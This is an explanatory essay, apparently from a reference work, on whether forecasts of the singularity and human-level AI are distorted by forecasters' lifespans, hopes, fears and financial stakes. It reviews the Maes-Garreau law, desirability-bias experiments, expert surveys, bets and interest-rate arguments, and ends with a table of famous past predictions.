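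If forecasters choose dates that fall after they retire to avoid embarrassment, their forecasts should also depend on age. A 30-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would need a date at least 35 years away, while a 55-year-old would need one only ten years away. Each additional year of age should again bring the earliest safe date one year nearer. The near-zero correlation therefore counts against this explanation too, unless forecasters expect people to forget their predictions.

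A more ordinary explanation fits just as well. Someone who thinks a technology is possible but can see that nobody is about to build it would naturally say it is a couple of decades away.

The data are too thin to support the common claim that forecasters always place AI the same number of years away. AI Impacts found that predictions from before 2000 put AI about as far in the future as later ones did, but most of the predictions in its dataset were made within twenty years of one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists the pattern as "moving horizon" bias, but notes that the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset.

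One of the paper's best-known findings, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, turned out to be a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones fell 16 to 25 years ahead. They took this similarity as a sign that expertise in AI did not help anyone predict its arrival.

Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the comparison to a misread column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether the prediction rested on "expert authority", one of eight labels for how people had arrived at their dates, and not whether the forecaster was an expert. Experts received that label if they gave their own opinion without explaining it, but not if they gave an argument. Laymen who relied on what experts had told them apparently received it too.

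As a result, Kurzweil, Brooks, Good and two other forecasters appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error. The error does not affect their lifespan test, which didn't use the column, or the total of 34 predictions out of 95.

For Grace's correction, Armstrong compared the groups again using AI Impacts' categories. This time 54% of researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups do differ, but the dataset includes only thirteen AGI researchers, so each one accounts for about eight percentage points of that group's figure.

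Across all groups the share was 36%, the same as the original share. But the new range covers about fifteen years rather than ten, so the forecasts in the cleaned-up data are less tightly clustered than originally reported.

### What these datasets leave out

All of these comparisons depend on how someone interpreted vague statements. AI Impacts points out that under Armstrong's rules, "AI will come in about 100 years" and "AI will come within about 100 years" could be recorded fifty years apart, because he might treat the second as a range and take its midpoint, even though the speakers probably mean much the same thing. A prediction counts as a hit if it lands within five years of a target, so a fifty-year error can easily change the result. AI Impacts' own rules have the opposite weakness, since they record a statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as a prediction of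 3000.

The larger gap is that Armstrong, Sotala and AI Impacts studied predictions of human-level AI, whereas Maes had collected predictions of uploading. Human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from death, so the law could be false for it and still hold for uploading or cures for ageing. Kelly's tally comes closer to Maes's original claim, but it tested only the weak form. Nobody appears to have rebuilt Maes's collection of uploading dates, so her claim remains untested for predictions of uploading.

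No one seems to have repeated the comparison for the predictions that AI researchers and executives published between 2023 and 2026. The closest comparison is from a survey of the Swedish public, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Older respondents tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligent AI sooner than younger ones did, with a rank correlation of −0.19.

The Swedish correlation has the sign that the Maes-Garreau law predicts, but the law can't explain it, because hardly anyone hopes to be rescued by an AI that nobody can control. Older respondents also expected a major rise in unemployment sooner, with a weaker correlation of −0.13, and people near retirement have little to gain from that. The result is also limited because 66% of respondents thought that uncontrollable superintelligence would never come, so they gave no date to compare with their life expectancy.

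Recent forecasts by people in the AI industry are often for dates so near that the strong form could hardly fit them. The blogger jessicata collected dozens of predictions made in 2025, many for 2030 or earlier. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years, and Altman thought it would probably arrive during the current American presidential term. The list favours near-term predictions because readers can check those soonest, so it does not represent forecasters in general.

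For a prediction of five years to match the forecaster's remaining life, he would have to be about 75. A forty-year-old who says "five years" would still have 35 years to live after the predicted date, so he could have given a much later, safer date that still saved him. Forecasters between thirty and seventy would have to spread their dates over forty years to fit the strong form, which is impossible if they all expect AI within ten. Almost all of them fit the weak form, but so would anyone under seventy who made a ten-year forecast for any reason.

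The list doesn't give the forecasters' ages. One reader had the impression that the older people on it, usually researchers, expected progress to come later. If that were true, it would be the reverse of the Maes-Garreau law.

Wishful thinking can influence a forecaster's date even when the date is unrelated to his lifespan. Someone who longs for AI may expect it as soon as possible, whatever his age. AI Impacts suggests testing for this by checking whether people who believe human-level AI will be good for society also believe it will come soon.

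## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome changes a forecast

If people who welcome human-level AI also expect it sooner, their hopes may have influenced their forecasts, but the forecasts may also have come first. For example, an engineer who concludes that human-level AI will arrive soon may take a job building it and come to welcome it.

Psychologists face the same difficulty with elections. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite a study of the 1932 American presidential election in which 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their candidate to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could newspapers that praised a candidate and also predicted his victory. Some voters may also have supported a candidate because they expected him to win.

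Experimenters avoid the problem by randomly assigning which outcome each participant has reason to want. They might promise half the participants $5 if one team wins and the other half $5 if its opponent wins, then ask everyone how likely the first team is to win. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should have similar knowledge and opinions on average. If the group promised money for the first team's win rates that team's chances higher, the money caused the difference. Psychologists use the term desirability bias for judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. The participants must have no influence over the result, since a runner who badly wants to win may train harder and reasonably expect to do better.

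### Guessing a result and judging its probability

In the oldest experiment of this kind, in 1951, a psychologist named Marks told children what share of each pack of cards were picture cards. Drawing a picture earned a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would earn them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. The gap was smaller in a 1953 repeat with university students, where 61% expected the marked card when it would earn them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

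Krizan and Windschitl combined twelve samples of adults, 841 people in total, who predicted outcomes in games of chance. The odds that people would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. For example, if half of them would predict drawing a card that loses them money, about 69% would predict drawing one that wins them money.

Wanting an outcome had almost no effect when experimenters asked for a probability instead of a guess. Across nine samples with 286 participants, it raised the outcome's judged likelihood by 0.01 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect.

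*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reported several of those null results. Participants saw a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. People who would gain if that colour was drawn gave no higher estimates than people who would lose, and in two of the four experiments their estimates tended to be lower.

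Bar-Hillel and Budescu then tried more lifelike questions, such as which of two firms would win a contract. Asking participants to imagine that they owned shares in one firm made no difference to their forecasts. When a ticket for a $75 lottery depended on the answer, they rated the profitable outcome slightly more likely, by about 0.15 standard deviations. In a last experiment, the ticket depended on whether the Dow Jones share index would move by at least 20 points in a week, and the bias disappeared again. A $20 prize for accuracy may have suppressed it.

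People can guess the outcome they want without misjudging how likely it is. If half the cards in a pack are marked, a participant who knows the chance of drawing a marked card is 50% has no reason to favour either guess, so she may as well guess the one she wants. Similarly, a forecaster who has to name a single year for the singularity, and who finds every year from 2040 to 2080 about equally plausible, could pick 2045 because he likes it. Readers would then be wrong to treat 2045 as his median.

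The null results for probabilities are less reassuring than they seem, because participants could often work out the answer by counting cards or beads, which nobody can do for the singularity. In contests and other less artificial settings, Krizan and Windschitl found a small bias in probabilities too, averaging 0.20 standard deviations across five experiments with 409 participants. They had to leave out two other experiments with null results because the necessary figures were missing, so the true average is probably smaller. Two of the five experiments put people into arbitrary teams for a darts contest. Members rated their own team's chances three to ten percentage points higher than their opponents rated them.

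People also bet more on outcomes they want. In one card experiment, 62% of participants placed larger bets on the desirable outcomes and 22.5% did the reverse. Those who bet more on desirable outcomes may have judged the odds accurately but disliked betting against themselves. Such bets can still mislead other people. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) describes two laboratory markets in which traders mistook hopeful betting for a sign of good information, which biased their own beliefs.

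### Football fans who kept expecting to win

A $5 prize may be too small to make people want an outcome very much. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied fans of American professional football, who already cared a great deal about the outcome. Before each week's games in the 2008 season, the fans predicted the winners and the margins of victory. Each week they could earn up to $3.50, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and the best forecaster won a $50 gift card.

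The analysis covered 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys. Their favourite teams won 50% of their games on average, but the fans predicted a win 69% of the time. They were as biased after four months of results as after four weeks.

Over the season, the fans got better at telling which games their own team would win, but they kept predicting too many wins. Similarly, someone who follows AI closely could learn which advances are likely to come first and still expect all of them too early.

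Massey and colleagues measured the fans' preferences rather than assigning them at random, so they had to rule out other explanations statistically. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after the researchers adjusted for the bookmakers' forecasts, the quality of the teams and how well the fans knew them. The bias also appeared in the predicted margins, so fans were doing more than favouring their team when both sides seemed equally likely to win.

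Some fans may have predicted wins out of loyalty without believing in them. Massey and colleagues could not exclude this, but they doubted loyalty explained the whole pattern, because fans were more optimistic in weeks when they wanted a win more, and their forecasts also favoured other teams they merely liked.

### Price forecasts and electric shocks

An unpublished experiment by the economist Guy Mayraz (2011) is closer to technological forecasting, because participants had to extend a trend. He showed them charts of past wheat prices and asked them to forecast a later price. Participants playing farmers would gain from a high price and those playing bakers from a low one, and everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. The farmers forecast higher prices than the bakers, and larger bonuses did not reduce the bias.

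The result has not replicated well. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2022 replication by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found a tendency towards pessimism instead. Other economists who offered people prizes found wishful thinking in one task out of three, or none.

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had failed because they offered gains. They thought people would deceive themselves more readily to escape anxiety, so they used threats instead. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and had to decide whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds.

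Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and correct answers could earn money, so their best strategy was to report what they saw. The experimenters kept switching which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the result. Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patches correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones.

Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. Across all four experiments, the 1,114 participants correctly identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. A fifth experiment, with 600 participants, presented the same kind of payment as either a loss or a gain. Participants again showed wishful thinking about losses but were pessimistic about gains.

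How this result applies to the singularity depends on how the forecaster sees it. Someone who sees it as a bonus is like the participants who stood to gain, who showed no wishful thinking. Someone who is anxious about death and sees a singularity in 2045 as the way to avoid it is more like the participants who were waiting for a shock. Kurzweil's critics have this second kind of forecaster in mind.

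People also differ in how prone they are to the bias. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but others showed the reverse. Those who were more wishful in one half of the trials tended to be more wishful in the other half (a correlation of about 0.5). We therefore can't infer much about any one forecaster's bias from the average.

Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reanalysed a recent set of experiments. The results of the first three held up even when Borghi and Shankar put back the participants who had failed attention checks. They could not find the data for the fourth and could reproduce the fifth only in part. Reanalysis can catch mistakes in the original analysis, but showing that an effect is repeatable requires an experiment with new participants.

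### What fear does to a forecast

If fear works as it did in the shock experiments, people who dread a singularity should underestimate its chances and give dates that are too late. Vosgerau (2010), in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, argued the opposite. He proposed that having a stake in an outcome makes people excited or tense, and that they mistake this feeling for a sign that the outcome is likely. From four studies, the last with soccer fans, he concluded that a stake can make both welcome and unwelcome events seem more likely.

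If he was right, people who hope for the singularity and people who dread it would both expect it too soon. Their agreement on an early date would then be weaker evidence than it seems, because strong feelings of either kind could have led them to that date.

In *Conceptual and Direct Replications Fail to Support the Stake-Likelihood Hypothesis*, De Molière and Harris (2016) ran close copies and new versions of the earlier experiments and could not reproduce the effect. Their Bayesian meta-analysis of the pooled results, which compared how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect. There is therefore little reason to think that a stake by itself makes people expect a disaster sooner.

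Paying attention to an outcome, rather than wanting it, might make people overrate its chances. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised participants money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. These participants gave the team a better chance than did those promised money if its opponent won. This looked like desirability bias, but the effect was about the same size when the researchers offered no money and merely described one team as "of special interest". Anyone who spends years thinking about the singularity might overrate its chances for the same reason, whether they want it or dread it.

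### Conditions that strengthen the bias

Ambiguous evidence makes wishful thinking worse. In the shock experiment, the gap between safe and dangerous patches was about eight percentage points for the faintest tilts and about 2.5 for the clearer ones. Football fans were most biased about evenly matched games. When a neutral observer would have given their team a 50% chance, fans predicted a win about 70% of the time.

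Forecasting the singularity decades ahead is far more ambiguous than forecasting a football match. There are no past cases to base odds on, as bookmakers have for football, and the forecaster has to choose which trends matter and how far to extend them.

More evidence does not necessarily reduce bias if it leaves room for interpretation. In an experiment by the psychologist William Klein, participants would win $15 if a particular contestant won a ten-round contest in estimating numbers of dots. Participants who had seen no rounds showed no bias, but those who learned who won the first round did, apparently because they read more into the result when it suited them. Having more data may likewise give a hopeful forecaster more opportunities to interpret it favorably.

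Four months of regular feedback did not eliminate the football fans' bias, although they got better at telling likely wins from likely losses. Someone who forecasts the singularity for 2045 gets no result until then, but can check shorter-term predictions about computing power or AI capabilities.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their hopes when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong, because they don't want to be badly mistaken or disappointed. This restraint should be weak when the forecast is for forty years away, since the forecaster may be dead by then and most readers will have forgotten the forecast.

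Paying for accuracy makes little difference. In the card games, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.09 when experimenters encouraged accuracy and by 2.31 when they didn't, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Engelmann and colleagues mention a later study in which offering as much as $50 did not correct football fans' optimism. In their own experiments, larger bonuses helped only in a task where participants could take their time and count coloured dots on a screen. In that task, the bonus reduced wishful thinking among people who worked harder and became more accurate.

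Paying people therefore seems to help when it gets them to collect better evidence. Someone forecasting the singularity can check old predictions or measure how fast AI systems are improving, but no amount of effort will let them inspect the 2040s as easily as a screen of dots.

### From small stakes to one's own death

None of these experiments put participants' lives at risk. Participants could win a few dollars or a lottery ticket, or receive a shock that lasted a twentieth of a second. The experiments don't support a simple rule that larger stakes distort judgement more, so a wish to escape death would not necessarily produce a far larger bias. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, participants reported more anxiety, but their wishful thinking did not increase by a statistically significant amount.

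The closest evidence comes from medicine. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, tend to be optimistic about their chances before testing, and many avoid the test. This looks like wishful thinking about their own deaths, but Engelmann and colleagues point out that nobody assigned these people their hopes at random, so the optimism could have another cause.

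The experiments also leave out people who can influence the outcome. If an executive who wants human-level AI by 2030 can direct thousands of engineers towards that goal, his wish is a legitimate reason to expect it sooner. He may still exaggerate his influence, but that is a different error from desirability bias. Most writers on the singularity can do little to change its date, so their wishes don't give them the same reason.

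Finally, most of the experiments measured guesses or probabilities, whereas singularity forecasts are usually years. The same bias in probability can shift a forecast by very different numbers of years. Suppose two forecasters have identical information, but one hopes for the singularity and the other dreads it. The hopeful one gives it a chance ten percentage points higher by any given year, which is the largest difference in the darts experiments. Their median forecasts will be ten years apart if both think the probability of arrival rises by one point a year, but only two and a half years apart if both think it rises by four.

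If a forecaster is very unsure of the timing, a bias of that size could move his predicted date for the singularity from just after his expected death to just before it, but it could hardly change a forecast of 2200 to 2045.

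## Forecasters with other stakes: money, reputation and fear

A forecaster can gain from predicting a date even if he doesn't hope to live to see it. An executive who needs investors has a reason to name an early year, since few people will fund a company that expects to reach its goal in 2070. He also has a reason not to name next year, because he may need to ask the same investors for more money after the deadline passes.

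Concern for their reputations can lead researchers to predict earlier or later dates. A scientist whose method competes with a fashionable one gains if people expect the fashionable method to fail. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson thought that AI researchers, wary of the field's past predictions, concentrated on more modest kinds of AI to stay respectable. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggests that this could make their predicted dates too late.

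Wishful thinking should lead someone who fears an AI catastrophe to expect AI to arrive late. But they may have a reason to announce an early date, because a warning about 2030 attracts more attention and donations than a warning about 2090.

People's public forecasts can therefore differ from what they believe. A founder could privately expect human-level AI in 2050 but tell investors 2030. An anonymous survey gives forecasters less reason to do this, and a large bet makes it expensive.

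### The dates that company leaders and sceptics give

Leaders of AI companies give early dates. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

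In a video for potential buyers of Anthropic's shares, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an end to cancer and Alzheimer's disease within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). He was more careful about a week later, on the day the shares began trading. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that he said AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", but that results were still early and clinical trials would take time.

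These dates serve the financial interests of the people who give them. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.8 trillion. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each ended the week with shares worth more than $21 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal count in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* says OpenAI will probably sell shares to the public in 2027. Buyers would then have to decide whether to invest before anyone could check the March 2028 target. Companies may also set ambitious targets to motivate their staff, so this one is not quite a forecast.

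In 2007, as a doctoral student at Princeton, Amodei told a friend that the singularity would arrive by 2040, according to a New York Times report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. He joined the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu seven years later, so money can't explain when he started to expect one.

A critic could look for a more personal motive. Amodei's father died in 2006 of hepatitis C, which became curable a few years later, and Amodei traces Anthropic's mission to that loss. He was in his mid-twenties in 2007 and would be in his late fifties in 2040, so his date fell well within his expected lifetime, as would almost any thirty-year forecast by someone his age.

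He and his sister have also pledged 80% of their founding shares to charity. At that first week's prices, each would give away more than $17 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the financial explanation, but $4 billion is still a large stake, and someone with a cause to fund may want the shares to rise as much as anyone else does.

In 2026 Amodei also made statements that someone concerned only with the share price would be unlikely to make. In August, weeks before the expected listing, he conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). In September he published an essay calling on AI laboratories to slow down their most advanced research.

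Cynics argue that the essay's warning that a product may be too powerful to control also advertises the product's power, and that a leading company loses little from a slowdown that binds its rivals too. The columnist Parmy Olson had the opposite complaint about his proposal, in an article headlined *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026).

Financial self-interest is a less convincing explanation for warnings from employees who give up money. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

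Sceptics have stakes too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He left Meta to found a company developing a different approach, so he gains if investors share his doubts. But his investors also need his approach to work within a reasonable time. His financial interest therefore gives him a reason to predict that language models will fail, but no particular reason to predict that human-level AI is far off.

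LeCun also criticised language models for years while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Like Amodei, he seems to have held his view before he had a company to promote.

### People who forecast what they fear

Many people who fear advanced AI expect it soon. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a private summit. They defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

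Forecasters who saw more danger tended to give earlier dates, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). If dread made people push the date away, they should have given later ones. One plausible reason for the pattern is that an early arrival leaves less time to make the technology safe, so people who expect one have more cause for alarm. A small tendency to postpone the unwelcome event could still exist, hidden by this effect.

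The survey is weak evidence about how soon AGI will come, because people who expect it in 2100 have little reason to spend their careers on its dangers now. Safety leaders at a gathering would therefore give early dates even if nobody's feelings affected the answers.

Some safety researchers have made considerable personal sacrifices because of their forecasts. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which relays a New York Times report, describes Mike Winer, a thirty-year-old who gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit with eight employees. Most of his colleagues believed that people had only months or years left as the most intelligent beings on Earth. Some people in the wider safety movement have put off having children or stopped saving for retirement.

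These people have stopped saving for retirement, which is unlikely to be a way to impress investors, so they probably mean what they say, though they could still be wrong. Some outsiders regard the Berkeley community as an echo chamber whose members share houses and an office building and make the same grim predictions. In Winer's experience, the people who understand the technology best are the most frightened.

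A larger survey shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Among those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. The first group may have become alarmed by thinking about the subject, or they may have taken an interest in it because they were already alarmed.

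Grace and colleagues also asked respondents which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress than at present and 39% chose faster. If wishes influenced the dates researchers predicted, they would have made some dates earlier and others later, and much of the effect would have cancelled out in the average.

### Differences between groups of forecasters

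AI Impacts sorted its collection of published predictions by the forecaster's line of work. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median year from which each group considered human-level AI more likely than not, for predictions made since 2000. The number of predictions comes from a companion page, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
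| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

People working on AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. The figures for futurists and for everyone else are much less reliable, because each comes from only six predictions. The median across all groups was 2042, but Grace (2015) warned in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that an overall median depends heavily on which groups are in the sample.

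AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because of wishful thinking, because they know more about it, or because they chose the work already believing it would succeed soon. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, left another branch of engineering for AI after a conversation with friends more than a decade ago, according to IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026). If his friends had been indifferent to AI, he might have stayed in his old field, and surveys of AI experts would not have included him.

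In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the AGI researchers' predicted dates look much like the earlier half of the dates given by other AI researchers. We would see this pattern if the more optimistic half of the field had moved into AGI work without changing their minds.

AI Impacts estimates that selection accounts for at most the whole gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, or roughly two decades. It reasons that wishful thinking would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier, so selection need not explain all of the gap. This limit is only probable, because if knowing the problems well made AGI researchers more cautious, selection would have to be stronger than the gap suggests.

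Following the same people for years would better distinguish these explanations. If selection is a cause, people who enter the field should already have expected AI to arrive soon, as Amodei did. If money or hope is a cause, their predicted dates should move earlier after they join a company and receive shares in it. If insiders have better information, their predictions for the next year or two should be more accurate than outsiders' predictions.

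In the closest thing to such a study, forecasts moved in the opposite direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 and again in 2019 moved their collective date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. Their careers still depended on AI, so a professional interest in early dates does not explain the change. The 2019 survey cannot show how forecasts change when people acquire billions of dollars in shares.

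Grace and colleagues offer a more direct test of the financial explanation, since industry researchers have more money at stake than academics. They checked whether respondents' backgrounds predicted their dates for human-level AI. Most factors made no statistically significant difference, and working in industry is not among the exceptions they describe. By contrast, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect.

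Industry researchers were less likely to take part, however. In a sample of those invited, their share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents. Most of them are also ordinary employees, so the result is weak evidence about founders.

Early dates are common outside the AI companies too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most survey respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Officials and military planners don't sell AI models, though some may gain influence or funding from a new threat. The same institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) lists support for the project from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

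People with proven forecasting skill don't agree either. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters, who earned the title by predicting political events well, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, another group with a strong record, gave about 28% by 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Samotsvety had studied AI much more closely, and that the superforecasters had made predictions about computing power that turned out to be wrong. ChatGPT also came out between the two forecasts. The 18-year gap is about as large as the one between AGI researchers and their colleagues, though neither group consisted of people running AI companies.

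### Bets on the date

A losing bet costs money, so forecasters who don't believe their own dates should be reluctant to bet on them. The best-known bet on this subject dates from 2002, when Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor each staked $10,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. The winnings will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the bet's strict rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine must fool at least two of the judges.

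The bet shows that Kurzweil was willing to accept a definite test and a deadline. The money can't have mattered much to either man, and neither can keep the winnings. Both have far more reputation than money at stake. Even a clear win for Kurzweil would not settle whether his 2045 date for the singularity is right.

Few prominent people have wanted to bet on the newer, earlier dates. One sceptic offered to pay $10,000 if superintelligent AI arrived by the end of 2028, in return for the same amount if it did not. The well-known people he approached declined, and he suspected this was because they don't really believe in such early dates.

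A better excuse for refusing such a bet is that the winnings may be worthless, since a superintelligent AI might kill the winner or make everyone rich. Imagining a $10,000 bet at even odds, you might think superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving in time, but that you would have only an 80% chance of benefiting from the winnings if it did. You would then have a 48% chance of benefiting and a 40% chance of having to pay, so the bet would be worth $800 to you on average. If your chance of benefiting fell to 50%, you should expect to lose $1,000 on average, even though you still think you are probably right about the date.

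The solution is for the sceptic to pay first. He gives the believer $10,000 now, and the believer pays back $20,000 if the world is still recognisable in four years. This lets the believer enjoy the money before the event he predicts. The sceptic who made the original offer has agreed to a bet of this kind. For the believer, the bet amounts to a loan at about 19% a year. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming should be happy to borrow on those terms, though a bank loan at 5% would be better.

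### What interest rates imply

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argue that interest rates should already be high if markets expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human survival.

Their argument starts from a person deciding whether to save. If she expects to be much richer in thirty years, an extra dollar will be worth less to her then than it is now, so she will want to spend more today and save less. If she expects to be dead, she has even less reason to save. In both cases borrowers have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. In the standard textbook model, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is roughly

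r = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3% with ordinary growth of 2% and 31% with growth of 30%. If people were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in fifteen years, a thirty-year loan made today should carry a real interest rate of about 17% a year.

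Even bonds unrelated to AI should reflect this, as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains, because expectations about AI would change how much everyone wants to save. Yet thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real rate of about 2.5% in 2025, far below 17%. In the original version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

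Markets might well be wrong about something that has never happened. An investor who expects explosive growth by 2040 can bet against long-term bonds, but he makes little profit until other investors agree with him, which might not happen until the growth begins. People who expect an early singularity may also control too little money to move a market this large.

Other objections concern the theory. Some readers doubt that people would respond to approaching doom by borrowing and spending, since it makes sense to plan in case they survive. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, and new goods can make future money more valuable. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has good reason to save for it. If enough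 people shared Kurzweil's hopes for the singularity, their saving might lower interest rates.

People might also save more to own a share of the machines that replace them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled an economy in which households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more of its labour. One-year interest rates in his model rise to between 10% and 16%, although one might expect this competition for wealth to lower them.

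A more serious weakness is that low rates are compatible with a substantial chance of a singularity. In the example above, a 10% chance of the jump in growth would raise the thirty-year rate only from 3% to about 3.3%, and a 50% chance would raise it to about 5.3%. The effect is small because a saver cares mostly about the futures in which she will need the money. Rates of 2.5% are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't sure of explosive growth by 2040, and fairly good evidence that they think it less likely than not. We can't tell from rates whether investors give it a 2% chance or a 10% chance, because rates move by a few tenths of a point for many other reasons.

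A high valuation for an AI company doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect much faster economic growth. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.8 trillion, about forty times its annual revenue, judging by the $33.24 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could justify that price by taking over a large share of the world's office work, even if the economy grew at only a few per cent a year. An investor can therefore buy its shares and also lend to the American government for thirty years at 2.5% without contradiction.

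## How dated predictions of the singularity and human-level AI have turned out

Forecasters have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Several of the best-known dates have passed, and all of those were too early. This is weaker evidence against forecasters than it seems, because until human-level AI exists, only forecasts with early dates can be shown to be wrong. Someone who said in 1965 that it would take 200 years may turn out to be just as wrong as someone who said twenty, but the later forecast doesn't come due until 2165.

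### The famous dates

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the original sources of many early predictions to read them in context. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined several more. The table lists dates from both, along with Vinge's and Kurzweil's.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Due | Result |
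|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Machines pass for human about 30% of the time | About 2000 | Missed |
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years early |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
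| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

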